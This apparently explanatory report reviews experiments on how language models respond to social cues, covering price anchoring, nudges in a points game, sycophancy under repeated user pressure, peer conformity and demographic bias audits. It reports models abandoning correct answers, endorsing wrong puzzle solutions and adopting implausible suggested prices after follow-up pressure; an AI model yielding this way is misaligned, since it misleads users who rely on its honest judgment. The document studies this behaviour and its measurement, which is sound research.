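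Both models gave less weight to implausible prices. Haiku's average index over all sources fell from 0.14 for anchors of $100 and $30 to 0.04 for $160 and $10. GPT-5.4 Mini's index fell from 0.69 for the moderate anchors to 0.41 for $90 and $26, and 0.12 for $160 and $10. The anchoring index therefore depends on the anchors used, and a test with absurd anchors would make both models look more independent than they are. But even a suggested price of $1,000 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's average by $5.55, compared with $0.48 for Haiku.

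Giving the models less information made little difference. When the researchers replaced exact costs and margins with ranges, or left out the target margin and customer acquisition cost, the index for moderate anchors rose from 0.45 to about 0.5 in Haiku and from 0.69 to between 0.75 and 0.78 in GPT-5.4 Mini. A small increase is reasonable because other people's opinions should count for more when the facts are less clear.

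The results may not be typical of other models. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable and changed little or not at all with the price or its source.

### Suggesting the price after the first answer

The suggestions had a much larger effect on Haiku when they came after it had already recommended a price. In a follow-up message, Haiku was asked whether it was sure and then given the suggested price and its source. When $78 was in the original prompt, Haiku recommended exactly that price 14.8% of the time. After one follow-up, it did so 97.5% of the time, almost regardless of the source.

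In one conversation, Haiku first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium basic shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and described the shirt as a luxury item. It adopted this price in 12.6% of conversations after one follow-up and in 83.4% after up to five. It adopted a below-cost price of $10 far less often, in 13.0% of conversations. When Haiku didn't adopt a high price, it usually stayed close to its original answer, so few of its recommendations would be near the average.

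GPT-5.4 Mini adopted suggested prices less often. It answered with exactly the suggested $70 in 7.0% of runs when the suggestion was in the original prompt, and in 32.1% after one follow-up. This comparison overstates the effect of timing, because 85% of its answers to the original prompt were already within $2 of the suggestion. It never adopted a suggestion of $160, even after five follow-ups.

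Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment doesn't test their warning that simply asking "Are you sure?" can overturn a recommendation, because every follow-up also included a price and a source.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights in a points game

A default is an option that takes effect unless the decision-maker rejects it. Defaults and suggestions are examples of what behavioral scientists call "nudges", which are features of a choice that influence decisions without removing any options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to nudges in a game that people had played in an earlier study. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

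The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many points each type of prize is worth but hides how many of each type a basket contains. The player can reveal these quantities, usually losing 2 points for each one. The score is the value of the chosen basket minus the points lost. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

In some rounds, the game offered a default basket that the player could accept or decline. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of the prizes' value. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time, and GPT-5 Mini accepted it 99% of the time. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and both Gemini 2.5 models accepted it at rates not significantly different from people's.

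Accepting every default was a good strategy in this game. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when they had a default, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points without a default, less than it would have by choosing at random, and 179.5 points with a default. The researchers object that such models accept defaults indiscriminately, which would hurt them in a game with bad defaults.

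For 32 everyday decisions, Jhang asked models to estimate the probability that one of two options was better for a person. Some prompts said that one option had been preselected at random, so the default carried no information. Switching the default to the other option changed the average estimate by less than 2 points in all six settings. Switching an independent adviser's recommendation changed it by about 50 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 53 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models may therefore treat a default as evidence only when there is a reason to, but estimating what is best for someone else is a different task from choosing a basket.

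In other rounds, the game suggested a random basket. When the suggestion came at the start, people chose that basket 35% of the time, and eight models chose it significantly more often. When the suggestion came after a provisional choice, people accepted it 25% of the time, and many models accepted it 42% to 77% of the time. But o3 Mini, which had followed early suggestions more often than people did, accepted only 7% of late ones.

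The suggestions gave players some information, because the game also revealed one of the larger quantities in the suggested basket for free. In one example from the earlier version, the suggested basket contained eight prizes worth 19 points each. Those 152 points alone were more than an average basket was worth, so a player could reasonably choose it. The scores are better evidence that some models followed suggestions too often. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini scored about as well as people, but with suggestions they scored worse.

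The game also highlighted one type of prize by deducting 1 point instead of 3 for revealing each of its quantities. When the highlighted prize was the most valuable, people looked there first 94% of the time. When another prize was worth more, they did so 57% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o, 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet again behaved much like people. Looking there first was not always a mistake, because the deduction was smaller even when another prize was worth more.

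In a final test, the game revealed six quantities for free at the start, chosen either at random or to help a human player as much as possible. The helpful selection raised people's average score from 163 to 175 and GPT-5's from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 with either selection. It accepted every default but gained little from better information, so a model that readily follows cues doesn't necessarily use evidence well.

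### What reasoning changed and what it cost

More reasoning made GPT-5 less responsive to most of these cues. With minimal reasoning, it accepted 99% of defaults and followed 64% of early suggestions. It still followed 60% of early suggestions with low reasoning, but with medium reasoning it no longer differed significantly from people in how often it followed them. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted defaults less often than people did. This isn't clearly an improvement, because accepting the default usually led to a better result.

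Misleading highlights had less influence on GPT-5 as its reasoning increased, but more influence on Gemini 2.5 Pro at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. Asking models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human games, didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

Cherep and colleagues estimate that, in the rounds with a default, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning as with minimal reasoning, and over 100 times as much with medium reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, perhaps because it put more effort into evaluating the offer. Prices and models have since changed, but a company that turns reasoning down to save money should repeat its tests at the cheaper setting.

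### Do known answers protect against anchors?

The near-zero indices for random numbers in Jhang's study are less reassuring than they look, because a model that can already answer a question doesn't need an anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol could answer about 80% of the pilot questions. If random numbers influenced it only on the remaining 20%, an index of 0.4 on those questions would produce an average of 0.08, which is within the confidence interval. The study therefore can't rule out that the model is about as susceptible as people when it can't answer the question. Jhang downgraded the planned anchoring tests for this model and both Gemini settings to descriptive results because they could answer so many of the questions.

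Knowing the answer gave less protection against the reliable source. If GPT-6.1 Sol had ignored the source whenever it knew the answer and copied it otherwise, its index would have been about 0.2. The actual index was 0.43, so the model probably abandoned some answers it would have gotten right on its own. This estimate is rough because the pilot used few questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning didn't follow the source at all on average.

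A model's confidence may affect anchoring more than its knowledge does. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that confident models can resist anchors even when they are wrong, while less confident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resisting an anchor therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) concludes from Owusu and Feldman's results that anchoring is not simply a lack of factual knowledge.

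Salaries and pilot suitability scores usually have no known answer that would limit an anchor's effect on the model. An airline would therefore learn more by testing such judgments than by testing factual questions. It could estimate the model's confidence by measuring how much the model's answers vary without an anchor.

### Are people a fair standard?

Comparing a model with people shows whether it is unusually responsive to a cue, but not whether its response is wrong. A random number should have no effect on an estimate, so the correct index is zero even if people's is 0.5. Accepting a default is sensible when it is usually good, so a model that does so more often than people may be making better decisions. In the points game, the scores provide a standard independent of human behavior.

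A comparison between models and people also has to use the same task. The human index of 0.4 to 0.6 is a general figure, and the pricing experiment shows how much an index can change with the choice of anchors. A model's index of 0.3 on one set of questions therefore doesn't show that the model is less susceptible to anchoring than people are. The points game allows a better comparison because people and models played matching rounds.

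Human results are most useful when a company is deciding whether to replace people with a model. Even then, equal averages can hide a difference in risk. If 88% of people's decisions follow the default, some people may check it carefully while others always accept it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef point out that a model can repeat the same tendency across millions of conversations. An airline that relies on one model for every hiring decision loses the chance that another panel member would question the number.

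## How do cues combine, and what makes a model yield more?

The effect of a cue often depends on what else is in the prompt. An interaction effect is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of another. In the ABxLab store, an added label had a much larger effect when the products had equal ratings and prices. In Wang's auditor experiment, models yielded less to the partner when there was a hint of promotion.

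In the shortlisting example, a colleague's favorable remark raised a weak file's chance of making the shortlist from 20% to 50%, and a strong file's from 70% to 80%. The interaction is the remark's effect on the strong file minus its effect on the weak one, 10 − 30 = −20 percentage points. The effect of file strength gives the same interaction, because having a strong file rather than a weak one adds 30 points with the remark and 50 without it, and 30 − 50 = −20.

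### Percentage points and log-odds

The size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. The remark multiplied a weak file's odds by 4 and a strong file's by only about 1.7, so the table has an interaction in log-odds too. If the remark had multiplied both files' odds by 4, the strong file would have risen from 70% to about 90%, a gain of 20 points against 30 for the weak file. The interaction would then be zero in log-odds but still −10 percentage points, about half of the table's 20-point interaction.

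An interaction can also appear in the odds but not in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 45% to 55% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 3.4 and the second by 1.5. An interaction is certain to appear on both scales only if the remark helps one kind of file and harms the other, or affects one kind and not the other.

An airline that wants to know how many extra pilots a remark puts on the shortlist should measure the effect in percentage points. Log-odds are better for judging whether the model gives the remark less weight when the file is strong, because under Bayes' rule a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds of a belief whatever its starting probability.

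### Interactions without a natural baseline

A difference of differences needs a baseline combination, here a weak file with no remark, but many attributes have no natural baseline level. If the speaker can be a friend, a colleague or an expert, any of the three could be the baseline. Egami and Imai (2019) showed in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* that the choice of baseline changes how large the interactions look relative to each other, because every combination that shares a level with the baseline has an interaction of zero by definition.

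They proposed the average marginal interaction effect (AMIE), which is the effect of a combination beyond the sum of the average effects of its parts. The shortlisting table gives these values, in percentage points:

| Combination | Gain over a weak file with no remark | Sum of the average effects | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak file with the remark | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Strong file with no remark | 50 | 40 | +10 |
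| Strong file with the remark | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the tester instead uses a weak file with the remark as the baseline. Every AMIE falls by 10 points, so the gap between any two of them stays the same. The AMIE for a strong file with the remark is still 10 points below that for a weak file with the remark. With the conventional measure, the gap between these two files is 20 points under the original baseline and zero under the new one.

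The AMIE does depend on how often each level occurs. If 80% of the files were weak, the remark's average effect would be 26 points instead of 20, and the AMIE for a strong file with the remark would be −6 instead of 0. The difference of differences would still be −20. To show how the remark's effect changes between weak and strong files, a tester can report the difference of differences directly. The AMIE is more useful for comparing many combinations at once.

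Egami and Imai applied it to an experiment in Uganda, in which 544 villagers chose between invented presidential candidates. The original analysis found that voters favored candidates of their own ethnic group only if they had a good record in office, and Egami and Imai's analysis also found an interaction between ethnicity and record. The four attributes made 84 possible candidates. With so few respondents, the researchers had to assume that no three attributes interacted.

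### Why interactions need so much data

Interactions are expensive to estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains the arithmetic. Suppose an experiment has *N* observations, split equally among the four cells of a two-by-two table, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect compares two halves of the data, and its standard error is

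√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The interaction combines four quarters of the data, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the experiment needs 4² = 16 times as many observations to estimate the interaction with the same relative precision.

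An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default. In the shortlisting table, the interaction and the main effect are both 20 points, so the factor is 4. If the remark added 40 points to weak files and nothing to strong ones, the interaction would be twice the main effect and would need no extra data. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommendations on whether a second variable reverses an effect, removes it or only weakens it.

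If an airline's model shortlists about half of all files, the airline needs about 200 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point main effect. For the same chance of detecting an interaction, it needs about 800 files if the interaction is 20 points and about 3,100 if it is 10 points. These have to be different files, not repeated runs of the same ones.

### Which tasks make models give in?

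In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) varied the task, the model and the way a user applied pressure. Their experiment was large enough to compare these influences and their interactions. They grouped the tasks into regions by how hard the user's claim is to check and whether training discourages a model from agreeing with it. For example, training usually discourages models from taking sides on abortion, but not from recommending a warm bath.

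Each conversation began with a question that gave no opinion. In the next three messages, a scripted user pushed one answer more and more directly. One condition used only these pushes, and the other twelve added a sentence before each one. In eight of the twelve, the added sentence used a fallacy, such as a claim that everyone agrees, and in four it used an emotion, such as hopelessness. Eight models answered 200 questions in all 13 conditions with reasoning turned off, and two of them repeated this at maximum reasoning. Two judge models graded the resulting 103,939 replies. A majority of three human annotators agreed with the judges on 118 of 120 replies that both judges had graded the same way.

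The main outcome is how often the model's last reply endorsed the pushed answer, excluding conversations where its first reply already had. The table gives the average rate across the eight models with reasoning off, and the lowest and highest rates for a single model. The average for equations is calculated from each model's results.

| Task | What the user pushes | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
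| Simple facts | Lyon is the capital of France | 1.3% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Shallow puzzles | An answer that one clue contradicts | 6.4% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Linear equations | Wrong values for 4 to 8 unknowns | 6.4% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Deep puzzles | An answer that only 4 to 16 clues together contradict | 29.7% | 10.5% | 57.8% |
| Unknowable quantities | An exact number of stars in a distant galaxy | 8.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
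| Contested policy | A position on a topic such as abortion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% | 38.6% | 99.5% |

The puzzles precisely measure how hard a claim is to check. Each describes a row of houses with clues about who lives in them, and a solver program computed the smallest set of clues that rules out the answer being pushed on the model. The researchers asked two questions about each of 12 puzzles, a shallow one that needed fewer clues and a deep one that needed more, so the model saw the same clues for both. All eight models gave in more often on the deep questions, by 7 to 43 percentage points. The average rate rose from 6.4% when one clue was enough to 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. There were only three puzzles at each depth, and the deeper ones were also larger, so exactly how the rate rises with depth is uncertain.

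Deep questions are harder both to answer and to check. The equations help separate these two difficulties, because a model that can't solve the system can still refute the user's values by substituting them into one equation. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems, but its last reply endorsed the user's wrong values in only 1.2% of conversations. An easy check therefore seems to protect a model that doesn't know the answer, though the protection was slow to take effect. The same model endorsed the user's values at some point in 27.6% of conversations before withdrawing its endorsement.

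Yang and colleagues also classified each deep puzzle as solvable for a given model if the model's first answer was right in at least 80% of the other twelve conditions, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. Models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about solvable puzzles and 35.5% of those about unsolvable ones. Even when a model's first answer to an unsolvable puzzle was right, it gave in 38.6% of the time. This is a problem for the harmful revision rate, which treats lucky guesses the same as correct answers that the model can produce reliably.

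With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all the deep puzzles it finished, up from 70%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%, up from 24%. The rate of giving in on these puzzles fell to zero for both models, from 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude's drop is overstated because some of its replies on the largest puzzles ran past the length limit and were left out. In conversations observed at both settings, the drop was 7.8 points. Reasoning had less effect on personal choices, where there was nothing to check. Claude's endorsement of them fell from 44% to 25%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

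### How much does each factor explain?

To compare the factors, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the results for the eight models with reasoning off. They measured its fit with McFadden's R², which is zero for a model that gives every conversation the same probability and rises towards one as predictions improve. The full regression scored 0.523. They then removed each factor along with all its interactions:

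| Factor removed | Loss in R² |
|---|---|
| Task | 0.485 |
| Model | 0.139 |
| Pressure tactic | 0.009 |

The losses add up to 0.633, more than the total of 0.523, so they are not shares of that total. The sum is larger because the factors share interactions. Removing either the task or the model also removes the interaction between them, so both losses include it.

They also depend on the range of tasks. The questions ran from the capital of France to how to spend an evening, which guarantees large differences between tasks. The choice of model would matter much more in an experiment with only deep puzzles, on which models' rates ranged from 10.5% to 57.8%. Part of the task effect also comes from models agreeing where agreement is reasonable. Endorsing a personal choice usually isn't an error, since someone who keeps asking for a warm bath probably wants one, and that preference is relevant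 by most standards.

The very small figure for tactics needs the most careful interpretation, because all 13 conditions included the repeated push and the experiment measures only what an extra sentence adds to it. The regression also sorted the conditions into three groups (plain, fallacy and emotion), which hides differences within each group. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations. The most effective wording, a claim that everyone agrees, succeeded in 17.4%. That is almost twice the 9.1% for the least effective, an ultimatum that the model either agrees or doesn't care about helping. These effects partly cancel out when the regression averages over them.

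One condition combined two cues, a claim of expertise and the ultimatum, which makes it possible to calculate an interaction:

| | No ultimatum | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| **No claim of expertise** | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| **Claim of expertise** | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The claim of expertise added 0.9 points without the ultimatum and 2.6 points with it, an interaction of 1.7 points. If we treat the conversations as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −1.8 to 5.2 points. Even with more than 1,400 conversations in each cell, the experiment can't show whether the two cues reinforce each other, the difficulty Gelman describes.

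A tactic can also have a large effect on one model in one kind of task while barely changing the overall R². When the user's stated mood went from joyful to worried, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 85% after the first push to 30% after the second. When the user was hopeless throughout, endorsement was 72% after the second push. Each figure comes from at most 24 conversations, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

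### Does uncertainty make models conform?

The unsolvable puzzles suggest that models give in mainly when they are unsure, and other experiments have measured uncertainty directly. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each to see how much the answers varied. It then suggested a new, wrong option and recorded how often the model switched to it.

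| Questions | Switched after consistent answers | Switched after varying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made the most difference in Llama 3.3 70B, which switched its answer on 7% of economics questions when its earlier answers were consistent and 77% when they varied. Uncertainty made almost no difference in OLMo 3.1 32B on business questions.

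Some increase is expected, because any cue changes close decisions more easily than clear ones. The numbers in the column for consistent answers are more surprising. The paper calls these switches "pure sycophancy" because the model had seemed certain. But a model can give the same answer 100 times and still be wrong, so some switching may be sensible. In this experiment the new option was always wrong, but the model had no way to detect that.

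Authority interacted with uncertainty differently across models. Attributing the suggestion to a physician or an economist made Mistral and Qwen 2.5 switch more often even when their answers had been consistent. In GPT-5.4, the attribution mainly changed how steeply switching rose with uncertainty, and in OLMo it did both. Testing authority only on easy questions could therefore miss its effect on GPT-5.4.

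*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) varied how reliable the information was. Nine models each received one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy: 70% in an investment task, 66.7% in a medical task and 55% in a legal task. The paper estimates how much weight the models gave each source, where a weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule. In the investment and medical tasks, every weight was below 1. In the legal task, the models gave the private clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers about 1.55. The paper concludes that high uncertainty makes models rely too much on the crowd, as a person under social pressure might.

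The evidence for this is weak. Only the legal task had 55% accuracy, so the overweighting might come from the subject rather than the uncertainty. The weight scale also makes the overweighting look larger than it is. An adviser who is right 55% of the time should move a belief from 50% to 55%, and a weight of 1.55 moves it to about 58%. In the medical task, the belief should move from 50% to 66.7%, but a weight of 0.66 moves it only to 61%. The models' error was therefore larger in percentage points in the medical task, where they gave the advisers too little weight. They also gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights in all three tasks, which is hard to explain if social pressure was the cause.

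Seo and colleagues found that the effect of an opinion's framing depends on how hard the question is. When the user's opinion was correct, the choice of source and the user's confidence made the most difference on the hardest questions. When it was wrong, most framings made little difference at any difficulty. One exception was presenting the opinion as shared with the model, by asking "What do we think the answer is?", which lowered average accuracy by 29 points and had its strongest effect on fairly easy questions. The effect was probably weak on the hardest questions because the model already gets most of them wrong, so a wrong opinion can't lower accuracy much further (a floor effect).

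The effect of confidence may also depend on who expresses it. Confident users were more persuasive in the experiment by Seo and colleagues, but *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that confidence did not make peers more persuasive, while giving a reason did. In the same study of 23 models, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on a general knowledge exam, and four wrong peers who agreed with each other overturned 22.8%, about twice as many.

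### How far away is the suggestion?

In moral questions, a model may yield more to a view that is close to its own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. They then showed each model its earlier rating and an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. When that position was one or two points away from the model's rating, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24%. A judge model's ratings of the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of this difference.

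The pattern didn't carry over to a smaller test with 17 factual questions, where three of four models showed no clear effect of distance and Qwen 3.7 Max never moved towards the wrong answer. The number of allies also mattered. In simulated group discussions of the dilemmas, the more capable models tended to resist a majority but yield to a unanimous group, as Asch's participants did. Wang and Koch argue from these results that a single rate of giving in hides how a model's behavior changes with the situation.

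### Does one susceptibility score per model make sense?

A single score is useful only if a model that yields more than others on one task also does so on most tasks. Yang and colleagues' results only partly support this pattern. They ranked the eight models on each kind of task and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.53, which, for the seven kinds of task in their main results, corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.45 between pairs of rankings.

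Some models have a general tendency to yield. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest or second-highest rate on all seven tasks, so it would look easy to sway on almost any test. Gemini 3 Flash is much harder to summarize. It endorsed wrong solutions to equations in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 8.6% for Grok 4.3, but endorsed the user's personal choice in 99.5%, compared with 38.6% for Grok. Which of the two ranks as more independent would therefore depend on whether a benchmark used equations or personal choices.

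In the regression, too, the model and the tactic together explain very little when the task is left out (R² = 0.038). Knowing which model is answering therefore helps very little in predicting whether it will give in, unless one also knows the question.

Other evidence on this is harder to interpret. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the separate tests in an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench. Those tests include taking the user's side in a dispute and accepting a user's delusion, which may be different behaviors grouped under one name. Seo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 across 14 models between abandoning a correct answer after the user gives a wrong opinion and abandoning one after the user gives a correct opinion. A model that switches to a wrong answer after hearing the right one isn't deferring to the user, so this correlation partly measures how unstable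 the models are.

The same researchers give a better reason to report more than one number. Qwen models followed opinions the most, but phrasing affected them relatively little, while Mistral and Llama 3 models were more sensitive to it. A test with one wording might therefore give a fair estimate of how much a Qwen model defers to users, but the result for a Mistral model would depend much more on which wording the tester chose.

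## Does the verdict change with the way the test is built?

Researchers have been auditing language models for racial and gender bias longer than they have been testing deference to colleagues or anchors. They have reached opposite conclusions about bias in some of the same models, which shows how much a result can depend on the design of the test.

### Opposite findings

Gaebler and colleagues found that models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher. In GPT-3.5, this persisted when they told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they changed the employer from a racially diverse school district in Texas to a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), they suspect that the advantage comes from post-training, a later stage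 of training that is partly meant to correct such biases.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists four audits in which models disadvantaged women or minorities, although studies of some of the same models found the reverse. Nghiem, Prindle and others (2024) found both results in one audit. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing from a group, but gave them lower salaries than candidates with male names when setting one salary at a time.

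Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that the direction of the bias reversed between generations of models. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented profiles that were identical except for the name, each matched to a real job posting, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose to call applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, the same direction of bias that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

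However, all the evidence about the older generation comes from one model, GPT-3.5, which Gaebler and colleagues found to favor minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but their tests also differed. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating based on a full application, while the other team asked for a single word about a short profile.

### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

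Lukk proposes that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement. In his experiment, 14 models judged invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signaled the claimant's race and gender. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also had small advantages. When the models ranked several appeals together, the only statistically clear reversal was for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 places behind white ones on average. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which could be chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants.

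The models also divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for names that signaled different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by making the appeals describe different situations, and equal division fell to 2%. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, so he concludes that audits with identical cases understate the disparities.

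Part of this increase may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation raises the average even if a model treats the groups alike. A model that always divides the money equally has no such variation. Even the larger gap was small compared with the effect of what caused the hardship. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

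### A replication in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3. In each of three areas, hiring, lending and medical triage, they paired each of 12 applications with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

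Before collecting any data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the difference between Black and white applicants in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking. It didn't. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The table shows some of the differences between Black and white names; positive numbers mean Black names did better.

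| | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 places | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The first two intervals exclude zero, so these models may well give Black applicants slightly higher ratings. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.0025, which would be convincing if it were the only test, but with 36 tests it would have to be below about 0.0014 (0.05 / 36) to survive the correction. The hiring advantage is in the same direction as the one Lukk found and about half as large.

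To find out how small a bias their experiment could detect, the researchers added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran the same analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the last included zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is only about 0.06 standard deviations, so the experiment would have detected a large bias but not one of the size in dispute.

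Equivalence tests provide better evidence on small effects. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, they ruled out a rating difference above 0.084 points and, after collecting more data, a ranking difference above 0.052 places. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, they also ruled out a rating advantage of the published size, but their ranking results were too imprecise to rule out the published penalty.

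They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Both effects had the same direction as in his study, but neither could be distinguished from zero. The reversal may therefore depend partly on the charity appeals themselves, or on allowing ties in the rankings. Either way, Lukk's result doesn't give a general rule for how format changes bias.

Several experiments on social cues also report that a cue had no effect, such as a client's objection in Wang's audit or a randomly preselected default in Jhang's questions. A tester can check such a claim by adding a known effect to the existing data. In the airline example, the tester could take the decisions from the version with the remark, randomly select some that went to the other candidate, equal to 5% of all decisions, and switch them to the colleague's favorite. The tester would then see whether the analysis detects the added 5 percentage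 points. This checks the statistics, but not whether the model processed the remark.

### Effects of the test itself

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference could be chance, so the advantage of being first was at least comparable to any demographic effect, but not reliably larger. In the hotel audit, being first had a similar advantage, worth about $12 a night, so a test of peers should also vary the candidates' order.

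Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in their own experiment that made a trivial change of wording appear to produce a large bias. They reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, and under one new wording, applications with Black names had an average rating of 3.01 and those with white names 3.43. But the procedure for assigning names in this subset had given Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications already averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the new wording made no difference.

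The same mistake could easily occur in a test of authority. If the partner happens to endorse stronger candidates than the junior colleague does, the model will seem to defer to rank. The tester can detect this by comparing the candidates' baseline scores (those given without any remarks) in every subset of the data.

### Ties and forced choices

Many audits require the model to pick one of two candidates. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested the effect of this requirement in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added short paragraphs about community activities and interests. Some paragraphs were neutral, and others hinted at one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine open-weight models compared each résumé with the same résumé without the paragraph.

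Seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when the instructions allowed it. Without that option, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first. They also tended to prefer a résumé with an extra paragraph, even though the paragraph had little to do with the job. A neutral paragraph won 64.8% of these comparisons, and paragraphs that hinted at the candidate's background won 58.8% to 63.4%.

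When the models had to choose between an Anglo candidate and another candidate, one group's selection rate was only 39% of the other's. This would look like severe bias, since US regulators treat a ratio of 80% or less as a warning sign of discrimination. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. When they scored each résumé separately, any common effect of background was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

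If two candidates compete only against each other, a ratio of 0.39 corresponds to a split of 72 to 28. Even a very weak preference can produce that split when the candidates are otherwise equal, because a forced choice records which candidate the model picks but not how strong the preference is.

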